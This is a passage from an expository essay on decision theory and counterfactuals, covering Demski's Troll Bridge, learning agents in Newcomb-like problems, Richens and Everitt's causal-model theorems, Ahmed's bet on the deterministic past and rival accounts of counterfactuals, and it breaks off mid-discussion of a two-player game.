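She loses $4.80 on the two deals if she takes both boxes and breaks even if she takes one. Had her counterfactual expectation been $1, she would have refused the second deal. Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, and therefore that EDT gives the correct counterfactuals.

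A defender of CDT can reply that the argument requires the agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still choosing, which Spohn and Levi reject. The defender can also reply that if the agent is certain she will take both boxes, she expects the opaque box to be empty, so her two expectations for taking both boxes are each $1 and she doesn't make the second deal. Her expectations for one-boxing still differ, but any bets on one-boxing will be void.

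The more worrying problem for Demski's conclusion is the Troll Bridge, where EDT agents behave foolishly. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, in which case the agent gets −10. Here the bad reason is that its axioms are inconsistent and have triggered the chicken rule. It looks as if a sensible agent could simply cross. But an agent that can reason about its own code argues as follows:

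1. Suppose I can prove that if I cross, I get −10.
2. Then my expectation for crossing is −10, so I won't cross because crossing looks best.
3. If I cross anyway, it must be because I proved that I wouldn't, and the chicken rule made me do it. My axioms are then inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing gets me −10, it is true that crossing gets me −10.

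By Löb's theorem, the agent can now prove that crossing gets it −10, so it doesn't cross. Demski says refusing would be reasonable if the agent thought its axioms were fairly likely to be inconsistent. But the agent refuses no matter how confident it was that they are consistent, which seems wrong.

Demski avoids the problem by keeping two expectations, one conditional and one counterfactual, that agree in every situation the agent actually faces but can differ in situations it merely supposes. Suppose both start at 10 for crossing. In step 1, the agent supposes it has a proof that crossing is bad. This lowers the conditional expectation to −10, but the counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. The agent would then cross because crossing looked good, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 3 therefore fails, the agent never gets its proof, and both expectations remain at 10.

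One might object that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that the troll would then be punishing everyone who doesn't choose as EDT does. Since EDT agents don't cross either, nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer seem foolish. Demski has not yet built an agent that works as proposed. Such an agent would need counterfactuals that are separate from conditional probabilities, although its actual experience would keep the two in agreement.

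Experience may not do this by itself. Suppose an agent using CDT's counterfactuals takes one box in the small Newcomb's problem and gets $10. It concludes that it would have got $11 by taking both boxes, and since it didn't take both, nothing it observes can prove this wrong. Demski hopes to solve this problem with something like conditional bets, which are refunded if the agent doesn't perform the act they are conditional on.

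### Agents that learn what pays

An agent that only keeps a record of what it did and what it received never has to prove anything about its own code, so Löb's theorem doesn't cause it problems. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of rationality for such agents. The agent faces a series of decision problems, and in each it chooses an option and gets a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't choose.

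The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. In every round, the agent also makes its own estimate of the reward it will get. To count as rational, it has to satisfy two conditions:

- Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If *e*ₜ is its estimate and *r*ₜ its reward in round *t*, the average of *e*ₜ − *r*ₜ must end up at or below zero.
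- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the sum of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over the tests falls without limit, where *h*ₜ is the promised reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent with limited computing power. In each round, the hypotheses bid in an auction. The winner pays the reward it promised, and receives the actual reward after the agent takes the option the winner recommended. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of money, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance so that it can bid again.

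In a repeated five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts the reward correctly whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate is always 1. Since its estimates can't be too high on average, it has to take the $10 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent may start out believing that the $10 is worthless, but it can't believe this forever, because it has to test the hypothesis that predicts a higher reward.

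The theory also handles a problem that an agent with perfect logical knowledge cannot solve. Option *a*₀ gives a reward of 0.5. Option *a*₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knows it will choose *a*₀, then *a*₁ looks better, and if it knows it will choose *a*₁, then *a*₀ looks better. So no deterministic agent can both know what the options are worth and choose the better one. A learning agent finds that it gets nothing whenever it takes *a*₁, and settles on *a*₀.

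Many theories of learning judge an agent by its regret, the difference between what it received and what it would have received from some alternative. By that standard, an agent that keeps taking *a*₀ does badly, because *a*₁ would have given a reward of 1 every time. But no agent can ever get that reward. The agent can keep its regret low by randomising in a way its environment can't predict, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require this, because reducing regret can lower the actual reward. This is a success for the pure-reality view, because the agent is better off without the counterfactual and the theory doesn't need it.

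These agents also learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the million is there whenever they one-box. However, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, not in any single decision. The agents also have to test options by taking them, which doesn't work if one of the options is to destroy the world.

### When learners two-box

Other learning agents don't do as well. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study agents that learn an average value for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest value. In their environments, the reward depends both on the act and on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. In their example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on one randomly chosen day will have fewer accidents. But if other drivers know that it is always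 careful, they may start cutting it off.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which act it will happen to choose. The rewards for an agent that nearly always makes the same choice are approximately:

| The agent's usual choice | Reward when it one-boxes | Reward when it two-boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | 10 | 15 |
| Two-boxing | 0 | 5 |

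If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, its average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so the best policy is to one-box every time. But an agent that usually one-boxes gets 15 whenever it tries two-boxing, so it begins to two-box more often. Once it usually two-boxes, its reward has fallen to 5, and one-boxing earns it nothing.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and learns accurate values, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose acts are all the best available given that the agent has that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. If the agent stops exploring, it may get stuck on one-boxing, which is the better policy.

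In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always chooses whichever city currently looks better can't follow this policy, so it never stops changing its mind.

These results don't conflict with those of Oesterheld and colleagues. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, as Bell and colleagues note, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy. The agent will then usually find the opaque box full when it tries one-boxing, and if the predictor is accurate enough, it will learn to one-box. When the predictor knows only the policy, the agent's records are still correct, but it should have sorted them by policy rather than by act. The same problem came up with the smoking lesion, and a defender of pure reality can solve it by comparing average rewards across policies. The 2026 paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning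 Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* similarly concludes from Bell and colleagues' work that agents in these environments should evaluate policies more directly.

The learner records only what happened, but in their mathematical description of its environment, Bell and colleagues define a reward for every act under every policy, including acts that an agent with that policy never performs. They use these rewards to decide which policies are ratifiable. So a learner can do without counterfactuals even when the theorist studying it uses them.

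### What an adaptable agent must know

A record of past rewards is less helpful when conditions change. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on the patients, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

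The changes in the theorem are interventions on parts of the environment, including random mixtures of interventions, and the agent knows which change has occurred. If it makes the best decision after every such change, one can work out from its decisions alone the causal connections among everything that affects its payoff, along with the probabilities. The theorem holds for almost all decision problems in the class it covers, and the only exceptions have finely balanced probabilities and payoffs. If the agent's decisions are only nearly the best, one can work out an approximate model, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small.

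The proof works by finding the point at which a change makes the agent switch decisions. With the payoffs in the first umbrella table, the walker should take her umbrella when the chance of rain is above one half. Suppose we tell her that someone will make it rain with probability *q*, and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the natural chance of rain is *r*, the overall chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*. If she starts taking the umbrella when *q* reaches 1/6, we can infer that *r* is 0.4. Similar tests reveal what she knows about causes. If we tell her that someone has replaced the forecast with a random one, she should stop relying on it. If she thought forecasts caused rain, she would still take her umbrella whenever the random forecast was for rain.

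Richens and Everitt conclude that an adaptable agent has learned a causal model, but this means only that its policy contains the same information as one. The agent doesn't have to store the model separately or consult it when it decides. Their theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and it covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as whether to carry an umbrella. None of the changes alters the agent's own decision, so the theorem doesn't help the program in the five-and-ten problem, which has to work out the consequences of a decision it may already know it won't make.

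In the later paper *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, make a related claim about agents that can achieve a wide range of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) offers further theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty. Another paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the original theorem to decisions that do affect the environment.

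The model in Richens and Everitt's theorem is a model of interventions, so the theorem doesn't prove that capable agents need counterfactuals. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest concerns what tends to go with what, the next what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Richens and Everitt show that an adaptable agent's decisions contain the answers to every question about interventions in the relevant part of its environment. Those answers don't generally settle questions at the highest level.

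Suppose that half of all patients with some disease recover if they take a drug, and half recover if they don't. The drug might do nothing, so that each patient would have had the same result either way. Or it might cure everyone who would have died without it and kill everyone who would have recovered. A randomized trial would give the same results in both cases, and a doctor deciding whether to treat the next patient needs to know only those results. But the cases differ in what would have happened to a patient who recovered after taking the drug. Without it, she would still have recovered in the first case but died in the second.

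## Betting on the past: what a counterfactual must hold fixed

An intervention has to come from outside the model it changes. A doctor can override a patient's habits because the doctor's decision isn't part of the model of the patient. If the model covers the whole universe and the laws are deterministic, nothing outside it can make the change. The philosopher Arif Ahmed based a decision problem on this difficulty. It requires only an agent who believes in determinism, with no predictor, lesion or source code.

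In Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Nobody ever wins or loses $10. But Bet 1 is better by $9 in both columns, and nothing Suzie does now affects the past. If *q* is her probability for P, the CDT values are:

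- Bet 1: 10*q* − (1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 1
- Bet 2: *q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 11*q* − 10

CDT therefore recommends Bet 1 whatever *q* is, although Suzie can work out that everyone who takes it loses a dollar. EDT values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1, so it recommends Bet 2. shminux's method also favours Bet 2, because it lists only two worlds, one where she takes Bet 1 and loses a dollar, and one where she takes Bet 2 and wins a dollar.

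As worded above, P implies that Suzie will take Bet 2, so one might think she has some control over whether P is true. Schwarz makes this complaint in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* and accuses Ahmed of tricking readers into agreement. Ahmed's more careful version avoids the problem. Suzie raises her hand to take Bet 1 and lowers it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she lowers her hand. In a world with the same ancient past but different laws, P is still true even if she raises her hand. So P depends only on what happened millions of years ago and on our actual laws, and Suzie can't affect either. Schwarz still doesn't share Ahmed's judgement about this bet.

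### Is this just Newcomb's problem again?

One could object that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor already had this structure. Ahmed replies that many thoughtful people take both boxes even when the predictor is perfect, but that everyone he asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. A perfect predictor is also easy to dismiss as a fantasy, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism.

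The defenders of CDT whom Ahmed asked also preferred Bet 2, but denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. They could defend this denial by crossing out the outcomes that can't happen, which leaves −$1 for Bet 1 and +$1 for Bet 2. Ahmed answers that CDT doesn't allow this, because it uses the same probability for P whichever bet Suzie considers. If she thinks P is 50% likely, CDT gives 50% weight to winning $10 with Bet 1.

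He also argues that Bet 1 amounts to a bet against the laws of nature. Suppose that Suzie in fact takes Bet 2, so P is true. To evaluate Bet 1, a defender of CDT imagines a world where she takes Bet 1 but the past is the same, so P is still true and she wins $10. But our laws and that past determine that she takes Bet 2, so a law must break for her to take Bet 1. If she in fact takes Bet 1, no law has to break, and she loses $1. In the worlds that CDT considers, Bet 1 therefore wins only where a law is broken, so taking it is like betting a dollar, at ten to one, that a law of nature will fail in the next five minutes.

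A defender of CDT might say that the theory applies only to agents whose acts aren't determined. Ahmed answers with a version that uses chancy laws. Let Q be another proposition about the distant past, and suppose that Q is 20% likely given Bet 1 and 80% likely given Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Bet 1 is now better by $2 whether or not Q is true, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. This version is less persuasive than the original because it has the same structure as the smoking lesion, where most people think the agent should smoke.

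CDT would also recommend Bet 2 if Suzie's act caused the past. Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed a theory on which one thing causally depends on another if the two would stay correlated even when a free agent directly controlled the second. On this theory, Suzie's act would causally influence the state of the world in 10 million BC. Ahmed doubts that this is a theory of causation, because under determinism it makes every act a cause of the events that determined it. He adds that anyone who accepts the theory should draw the surprising conclusion that everything we do influences the distant past.

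### Where Ahmed thinks CDT goes wrong

Ahmed explains the mistake with a tennis example. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all of their matches on clay. If you are betting on a clay match, you should ignore the 95%. Ahmed thinks CDT makes this mistake because it ranks the two bets by how they do across many nearby worlds, when only the actual world is relevant.

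This is very close to the pure-reality view, and Leong's 2021 objection applies to it. Suzie takes only one bet in the actual world, so comparing the two bets requires considering a second world. Ahmed's argument in fact relies on the two worlds that Suzie can't yet rule out.

Ahmed discusses the bet again in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which has a section on the openness of the past. He prefers to picture a decision as a choice between roads that were always separate, rather than as a fork in a single road. On this picture, Suzie chooses between a world where P was true all along and a world where it was false all along. The past differences between such worlds would normally be microscopic and of no interest to anyone, but Suzie has bet money on them.

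This suits a defender of pure reality while Suzie is still deciding. But once she has taken Bet 2, whether Bet 1 would have won her $10 or lost her $1 depends on how she constructs the world where she took Bet 1 instead.

### A broken law or a different past

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz states the underlying difficulty. We have no control over the past or the laws, so it seems we should hold both fixed when we evaluate our options. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together settle what we will do, so we can't hold both fixed and vary the choice.

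Gallow presents this as a puzzle, closely following the philosopher Cian Dorr. Suppose that the laws are deterministic and you have made a choice. Four claims are plausible:

1. If you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken.
2. If you had chosen otherwise, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had chosen otherwise, something that is actually true would have been false.
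4. If two things would have been true had you chosen otherwise, so would anything that follows from them together.

The initial conditions and the unbroken laws together imply everything that actually happens. So claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything would have been exactly as it is, which contradicts claim 3. If we gave up claim 3, nothing would depend on what anyone chose, and CDT would give every option the same value.

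Lewis gives up claim 1. On his account, the closest world in which you act differently matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle occurs, meaning a minor violation of our laws, after which the laws hold again. In Ahmed's example, Nixon didn't press the button on his washing machine, and we want to know whether his clothes would have been ready an hour later if he had. We imagine that a neuron in his brain fired when it actually didn't, causing him to press the button, and then work out what would follow under the laws.

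This works well for washing machines, but it also implies that a law would have been broken if you had chosen differently. Gallow points out that, on this account, our best theories of fundamental physics would have been false if you had decided not to read his paper. That seems wrong, because what you read has no influence on the laws.

Dorr rejects miracles and gives up claim 2 instead. In his counterfactual worlds, the laws hold without exception and the past is different all the way back to the initial conditions. Kment notes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that the differences might be very small. When Suzie takes Bet 2, Dorr's account implies that if she had taken Bet 1, the past would have been slightly different, P would have been false, and she would have lost $1. CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals therefore recommends Bet 2.

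However, Dorr's opponents can complain in turn that we have no influence over the initial conditions of the universe. Gallow adapts Ahmed's cases into a pair of bets, one of which causes trouble for each side. In the first, you are certain that there are never any miracles. In the second, you are certain that the initial conditions were *c*. The payoffs are the same in both:

| | No miracle, or initial conditions *c* | A miracle, or initial conditions not *c* |
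| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet *a* | $10 | $0 |
| Bet *b* | $1 | $11 |

Everyone who takes *a* gets $10 and everyone who takes *b* gets $1, so *a* looks better in both problems. But on Lewis's account, choosing differently in the first problem would have involved a miracle, so someone who takes *a* would have got $11 from *b*, and someone who takes *b* would have got nothing from *a*. Either way *b* is better by $1, and CDT recommends it. On Dorr's account, *b* is likewise better by $1 in the second problem, and CDT recommends it there. Gallow reports that Dorr considers such situations too outlandish for us to trust our judgements about them, and that James Joyce denies that they are genuine decisions.

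Kment finds a similar weakness in Dorr's account by rewording P. The new proposition is that the laws, together with the state the actual world was in yesterday, guarantee that the agent won't raise her arm. Because it refers to the actual world, the proposition is about our past even when we consider a world with a different past. Since Dorr's worlds keep our laws, the proposition is true in all of them or in none, and CDT again recommends the losing bet.

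Lewis's account also has trouble with another of Ahmed's cases. A scientist is almost certain that the universe obeys some deterministic laws L, and must either endorse or deny L in her paper. She cares only about being right. If L is true, then on Lewis's account it would have been false had she chosen differently. So if she endorses L, she is right, but she would also have been right if she had denied it. If she denies L, she is wrong, but she would also have been wrong if she had endorsed it. Denying L is therefore never worse than endorsing it, and CDT lets her deny L however strong her evidence for it is.

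### Repairing causal decision theory

One repair is to keep Lewis's counterfactuals but have agents ignore some of them. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) introduces it with the case of Simone, who believes in determinism. She is offered a bet that wins her a car worth $10,000 if a proposition H about the past is true and loses her $10 if H is false. She is 99% confident of H, but she also knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. CDT values the bet at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, although she can only lose by accepting it.

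Sandgren and Williamson accept that if H is true, Simone would have won the car by betting. They say that this is irrelevant to her decision because winning would require different laws, and to bet in the hope of that would be wishful thinking. Their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, has three steps:

1. Cross out every combination of an act and a state that the agent knows would require a broken law.
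2. For each act, adjust the probabilities of the remaining states so that they add up to 1.
3. Calculate the CDT value of each act using the adjusted probabilities.

For Suzie, this crosses out Bet 1 with P true and Bet 2 with P false, so the bets are worth −$1 and +$1 and she should take Bet 2. (In Sandgren and Williamson's own version, Bet 2 pays $2 if P is true.)

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent doesn't know of any outcome that would require breaking a law of nature. The theory therefore crosses out no outcomes and recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. But suppose the agent knows that the predictor calculated her choice from the past and the laws and couldn't have been wrong. Taking both boxes and finding the million would then require breaking a law, so the same three steps seem to recommend taking one box.

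Kment makes the connection with Newcomb's problem explicit. To evaluate an act, Kment says, the agent should consider worlds where she performs it and the "unaffected facts", which her decision doesn't causally affect, are as they actually are. She should also assume that those facts are compatible with the act. If Suzie assumes that the past and the laws allow her to take Bet 1, P must be false and she will lose $1. If she assumes that they allow her to take Bet 2, P must be true and she will win $1, so she should take Bet 2.

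The result is a mixture of EDT and CDT. An agent should use EDT on the assumption that the unaffected facts determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. Suppose the weight on EDT is simply her probability *d* that her act is determined, and a predictor is right 99% of the time in either case. EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000, so one-boxing is better overall if

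979,000*d* > 1,000(1 − *d*)

This is true whenever *d* is above about 0.1%. On these assumptions, an agent should take both boxes only if she is almost certain that her act is not determined. Kment acknowledges that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he rejects the principle that one should always prefer an act that is better in every column.

*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) argues that the counterfactual in the scientist's case should hold the laws fixed, and offers two ways to do this. The first allows impossible worlds, where the past and the laws are the same as ours but the agent does something they rule out. If L is true, it is still true in the closest world where the scientist denies it, so she would have been wrong to deny it. The second reads her choice as a bet on whether L holds in the actual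 world. The answer to that question is the same whatever world we imagine, but some versions of the case are designed to block this reading.

Impossible worlds raise the same problem as supposing a different digit of pi, because one contradiction seems to imply all the others. Williamson and Sandgren reply that impossibilities should be few and local, because each additional one makes a world less like ours. They follow Daniel Nolan, who points out that a world where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than a world where everything is true. This lets them compare impossible worlds, but they don't offer a precise measure of similarity.

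Gallow also keeps both the past and the laws, by giving up claim 4. On his account, if you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same, but we can't combine these to infer that you would have made the same choice. CDT then recommends *a* in both of Gallow's problems. Suzie's case is harder for this account. If both the past and the actual laws stay the same whichever bet she takes, P seems to stay the same too, and CDT would still recommend Bet 1. Unlike the agent in Gallow's own versions, Suzie doesn't know which column she is in, so the $10 still matters to her decision.

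| Construction | What it holds fixed | What it gives up | Which bet Suzie should take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lewis's miracles | The past, until shortly before the act | Unbroken laws | Bet 1 |
| Dorr's altered pasts | The laws | The actual past | Bet 2 |
| Sandgren and Williamson's selective theory | The past, as Lewis does | Any outcome known to require a broken law | Bet 2 |
| Kment's unaffected facts | Whatever the decision doesn't affect, assumed to allow the act | The same probability for P under both bets | Bet 2 |
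| Williamson and Sandgren's impossible worlds | The past and the laws | Consistency | Bet 1, unless combined with the selective theory |
| Gallow's causal counterfactuals | The past and the laws | Claim 4 | Apparently Bet 1 |

The theories that recommend Bet 2 either let P vary with the act or leave out the cases where P doesn't vary. In effect, Suzie treats her act as evidence about the past, as EDT recommends. Holding more of the world fixed doesn't help her, because that fixes P too.

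Elga argues in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that the problem is not limited to any particular construction. Many theories evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and working out what to expect. Elga argues that no theory of this kind can recommend both endorsing laws that the agent's evidence supports and taking two boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem whose payoffs depend on those laws. This is a serious problem for defenders of CDT, who usually want both. An EDT agent can endorse the laws and take one box without conflict.

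### Counterfactuals as convention

Perhaps there is no single correct thing to hold fixed. Gallow discusses Frank Jackson's example of a woman at the top of a tall building with no safety net. A friend says, "If you jumped, you would die." She replies that she has no wish to die, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Both seem right, because the friend holds the missing net fixed and she holds her wish to live fixed. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara tries to repair CDT by appealing to context.

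A commenter on LessWrong compared counterfactuals to the word "chair", which is useful even though people could draw its boundaries in several ways. Counterfactuals may be useful in the same way. If someone says that America would be richer today if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, nobody specifies how Oswald came not to shoot, but listeners still understand that the speaker thinks well of Kennedy's economic policies or thinks that his death did lasting damage. The commenter, who favours EDT, was happy to follow this convention in conversation but denied that it should guide decisions.

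This helps the pure-reality view account for remarks made in hindsight. When the teacher tells the student that she would have passed if she had studied, the teacher conveys something about how hard the exam was and how much the student already knew, both of which are facts about the actual world. The convention explains why the remark is useful even if no fact about another world makes it true.

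Leong agreed with most of this but thought that the counterfactuals people use in conversation and in decisions probably come from the same intuitions. As with the transparent boxes, though, convention can't determine which act Suzie should prefer, because people who took Bet 1 would still lose a dollar even if everyone agreed to speak as Lewis does.

### Leong's circle

If convention isn't enough, we need some other reason to prefer one construction. Leong looked for one by asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals. Someone about to publish a post doesn't expect the world to explode if she does. People also don't plan by considering only two worlds, one like ours and another with unicorns and fountains of gold. The obvious answer is that agents who reasoned like this would do badly.

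But to say that they would do badly, we have to imagine agents who reason differently, consider the situations they might face, and compare the results, which already requires a set of possible worlds. Suppose an agent builds her decision theory on a set W of possible worlds. When she asks which decision theory does best, she will use W again, and will usually conclude that agents who use W do best. Leong infers that we can only understand counterfactuals from within counterfactual thinking.

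Suppose Suzie takes Bet 1 and loses $1. If she uses Lewis's counterfactuals, she concludes that Bet 2 would have cost her $10, so she saved $9. If she uses Dorr's, she concludes that Bet 2 would have won her $1, so Bet 1 left her $2 worse off. In both cases, the counterfactuals support the choice that CDT makes when it uses them.

Leong doesn't think this makes counterfactuals useless. Citing an essay by Yudkowsky, Leong argues that all justification ends either in a circle or in something unjustified, and that a circle may be the better of the two. Leong also compares the view to Kant's claim that we must interpret experience through certain basic concepts. Kant thought we could know some things about space and time before any experience, but Einstein's theory led people to revise those ideas. Leong wants our starting assumptions about possibility to be open to revision in the same way.

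In 2022, Leong offered a $1,000 prize for the best post engaging with this idea. The winner, tailcalled's (2022) *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, argues that people made up counterfactuals but that causality is real. On tailcalled's account, the universe started in a highly ordered state and developed from it according to causal laws. The laws of physics also work in reverse, but almost no final state we might pick would lead back to such an ordered beginning. tailcalled takes this as evidence that the past really produces the future. On this view, a counterfactual is an altered copy of this causal system that we make because it is convenient for answering questions.

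Evolution then explains why we make such copies. It produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the ones that reason causally leave more descendants. This explanation needs only the fact that causal reasoners did reproduce more, not a claim about what would happen. It uses a table of kinds of agents, all of them actual, with number of descendants as the payoff. This explains well how creatures could come to use counterfactuals without anyone having justified them first. But our ancestors never faced Suzie's bets or Newcomb's boxes, so we can't infer from their success which construction to use in those problems.

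tailcalled also sketches a proof that favours CDT. Imagine choosing the code for an AI, and let *f*(code) be the future that results from running it. Suppose two programs behave identically except that the second follows CDT in more of its decisions. If the code affects the world only through its outputs, the computer has unlimited power, and we care only about consequences, then the second program does at least as well on average. The first condition rules out predictors who have read the code, as tailcalled points out. And *f* describes what would happen for each program we might run, although we will run only one, so the proof starts with a counterfactual and can't justify using them. A commenter, Martín Soto, made a related objection that one already needs a decision theory to judge whether one decision theory outperforms another. tailcalled had conceded that Leong's circle perhaps "sneaks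 back a bit" when we explain evolution causally.

### Prediction without counterfactuals

Another reply to Leong is that counterfactuals are no more mysterious than predictions. One commenter describes a counterfactual as the output of a model of the world for an input that nobody has observed. An agent who can predict what will happen if it rains can use the same model to work out what would have happened if it had rained yesterday. When someone objected that prediction requires counterfactuals, another commenter answered that both use a common mechanism, which calculates a result from an input in the same way whether the input describes the future or an event that never happened.

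This seems right about the mechanism, so an agent can learn to predict without first having a theory of counterfactuals. It may also be enough for ordinary purposes. A model of the weather and umbrellas doesn't include the walker's brain, so she can enter either act and get a sensible result. But a complete deterministic model of Suzie's world would take the past and the laws as inputs and return her act. If she enters a different act as well, the inputs contradict one another. The model doesn't determine which one to drop, so Lewis and Dorr could disagree about that even if they agreed on every prediction.

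Some commenters suggested that real agents can avoid the contradiction because they never know everything, and that an agent who knew too much could use a simpler model, similar to shminux's low-resolution ones. This gives Suzie the right answer before she bets, but, as with erasure, the result depends heavily on what the model leaves out.

One commenter objected to Leong's circular reasoning, saying that you wouldn't pay somebody £1,000 if his only argument was that you owed it because you owed it. That argument is worthless because nothing outside it could count against it. Leong's is better because agents who use counterfactuals also make predictions, which can fail. For example, someone who expects the world to explode when she publishes a post can publish it and find out. She needs some idea of what is possible to plan the test, but that doesn't guarantee that her prediction will come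 true.

No such test can separate two constructions that make the same predictions about everything that actually happens, as Lewis's and Dorr's do. In that case the circle is vicious, because neither side can use its own counterfactuals to show that the other's agents would do worse. Both sides accept that Billy would collect a dollar from Suzie every time she took Bet 1, and Ahmed thinks this is reason enough to take Bet 2. A determined defender of CDT can still answer that whenever Suzie took Bet 1, P was false, and Bet 2 would have cost her $10.

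## Games: moves that are never made

Suzie's payoff from her bets depended on the distant past. In a game, her payoff depends on another agent, who is also making a choice and may be trying to predict hers.

Take the twins who reason in exactly the same way and play the Prisoner's Dilemma in separate rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent these payoffs:

| | Her twin cooperates | Her twin defects |
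| --- | --- | --- |
| She cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction, so the arguments for each act are the same as before.

The twins match in both worlds on shminux's list. According to *Decisions are not about changing the world*, a world where they differ is no more possible than one where 1 = 2, and saying that they sit in separate rooms adds no information. The list assumes that the twins would match whichever choice the agent made, not just that they will in fact match.

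The standard analysis lists all four worlds. It assumes that the agent can vary her own choice while her twin's stays the same. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno sets out the usual defence, which is that even if everyone agrees that the twins will match, the other two outcomes are still causally possible because nothing the agent does in her room affects the other one. He states the assumption as a condition on beliefs. When a player supposes that she acts differently, she must keep her beliefs about what the other player will do. An agent who expects her twin to cooperate must therefore still expect it when she imagines defecting, so she expects defecting to yield $1,001,000. Bonanno points out that a standard definition of rationality, which goes back to a 1987 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, includes this condition implicitly.

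But game theorists don't apply the same condition to beliefs about other people. In an example of Aumann's, a player knows that her two opponents went to the same business school, but doesn't know what the school teaches. She can reasonably expect them to act alike without thinking that either influences the other. An agent could think about herself and her twin in the same way. Wolfgang Spohn proposed a kind of equilibrium that allows for such common causes, and mutual cooperation is one such equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bonanno concludes that an agent's belief that her opponent will match her may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational. For exact twins the belief isn't far-fetched, since they reason alike by definition.

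### Two agents who each list worlds

Jessica Taylor gave shminux a game in which the players can't simply assume that their choices will match. Each player chooses 0 or 1. If their choices are *x*₁ and *x*₂, player 1 receives 9*x*₂ − *x*₁ and player 2 receives 10*x*₁ − *x*₂.

| Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
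| 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

A player who chooses 1 loses 1 unit of payoff and gives the other player 9 or 10. Taylor made the payoffs unequal so that two players who use the same method still face different problems.

Suppose both players choose by listing worlds. Player 1 simulates player 2 to find out what happens if she chooses 0. But player 2 is asking the same kind of question, so he simulates player 1, who simulates player 2, and so on, and neither ever finishes.

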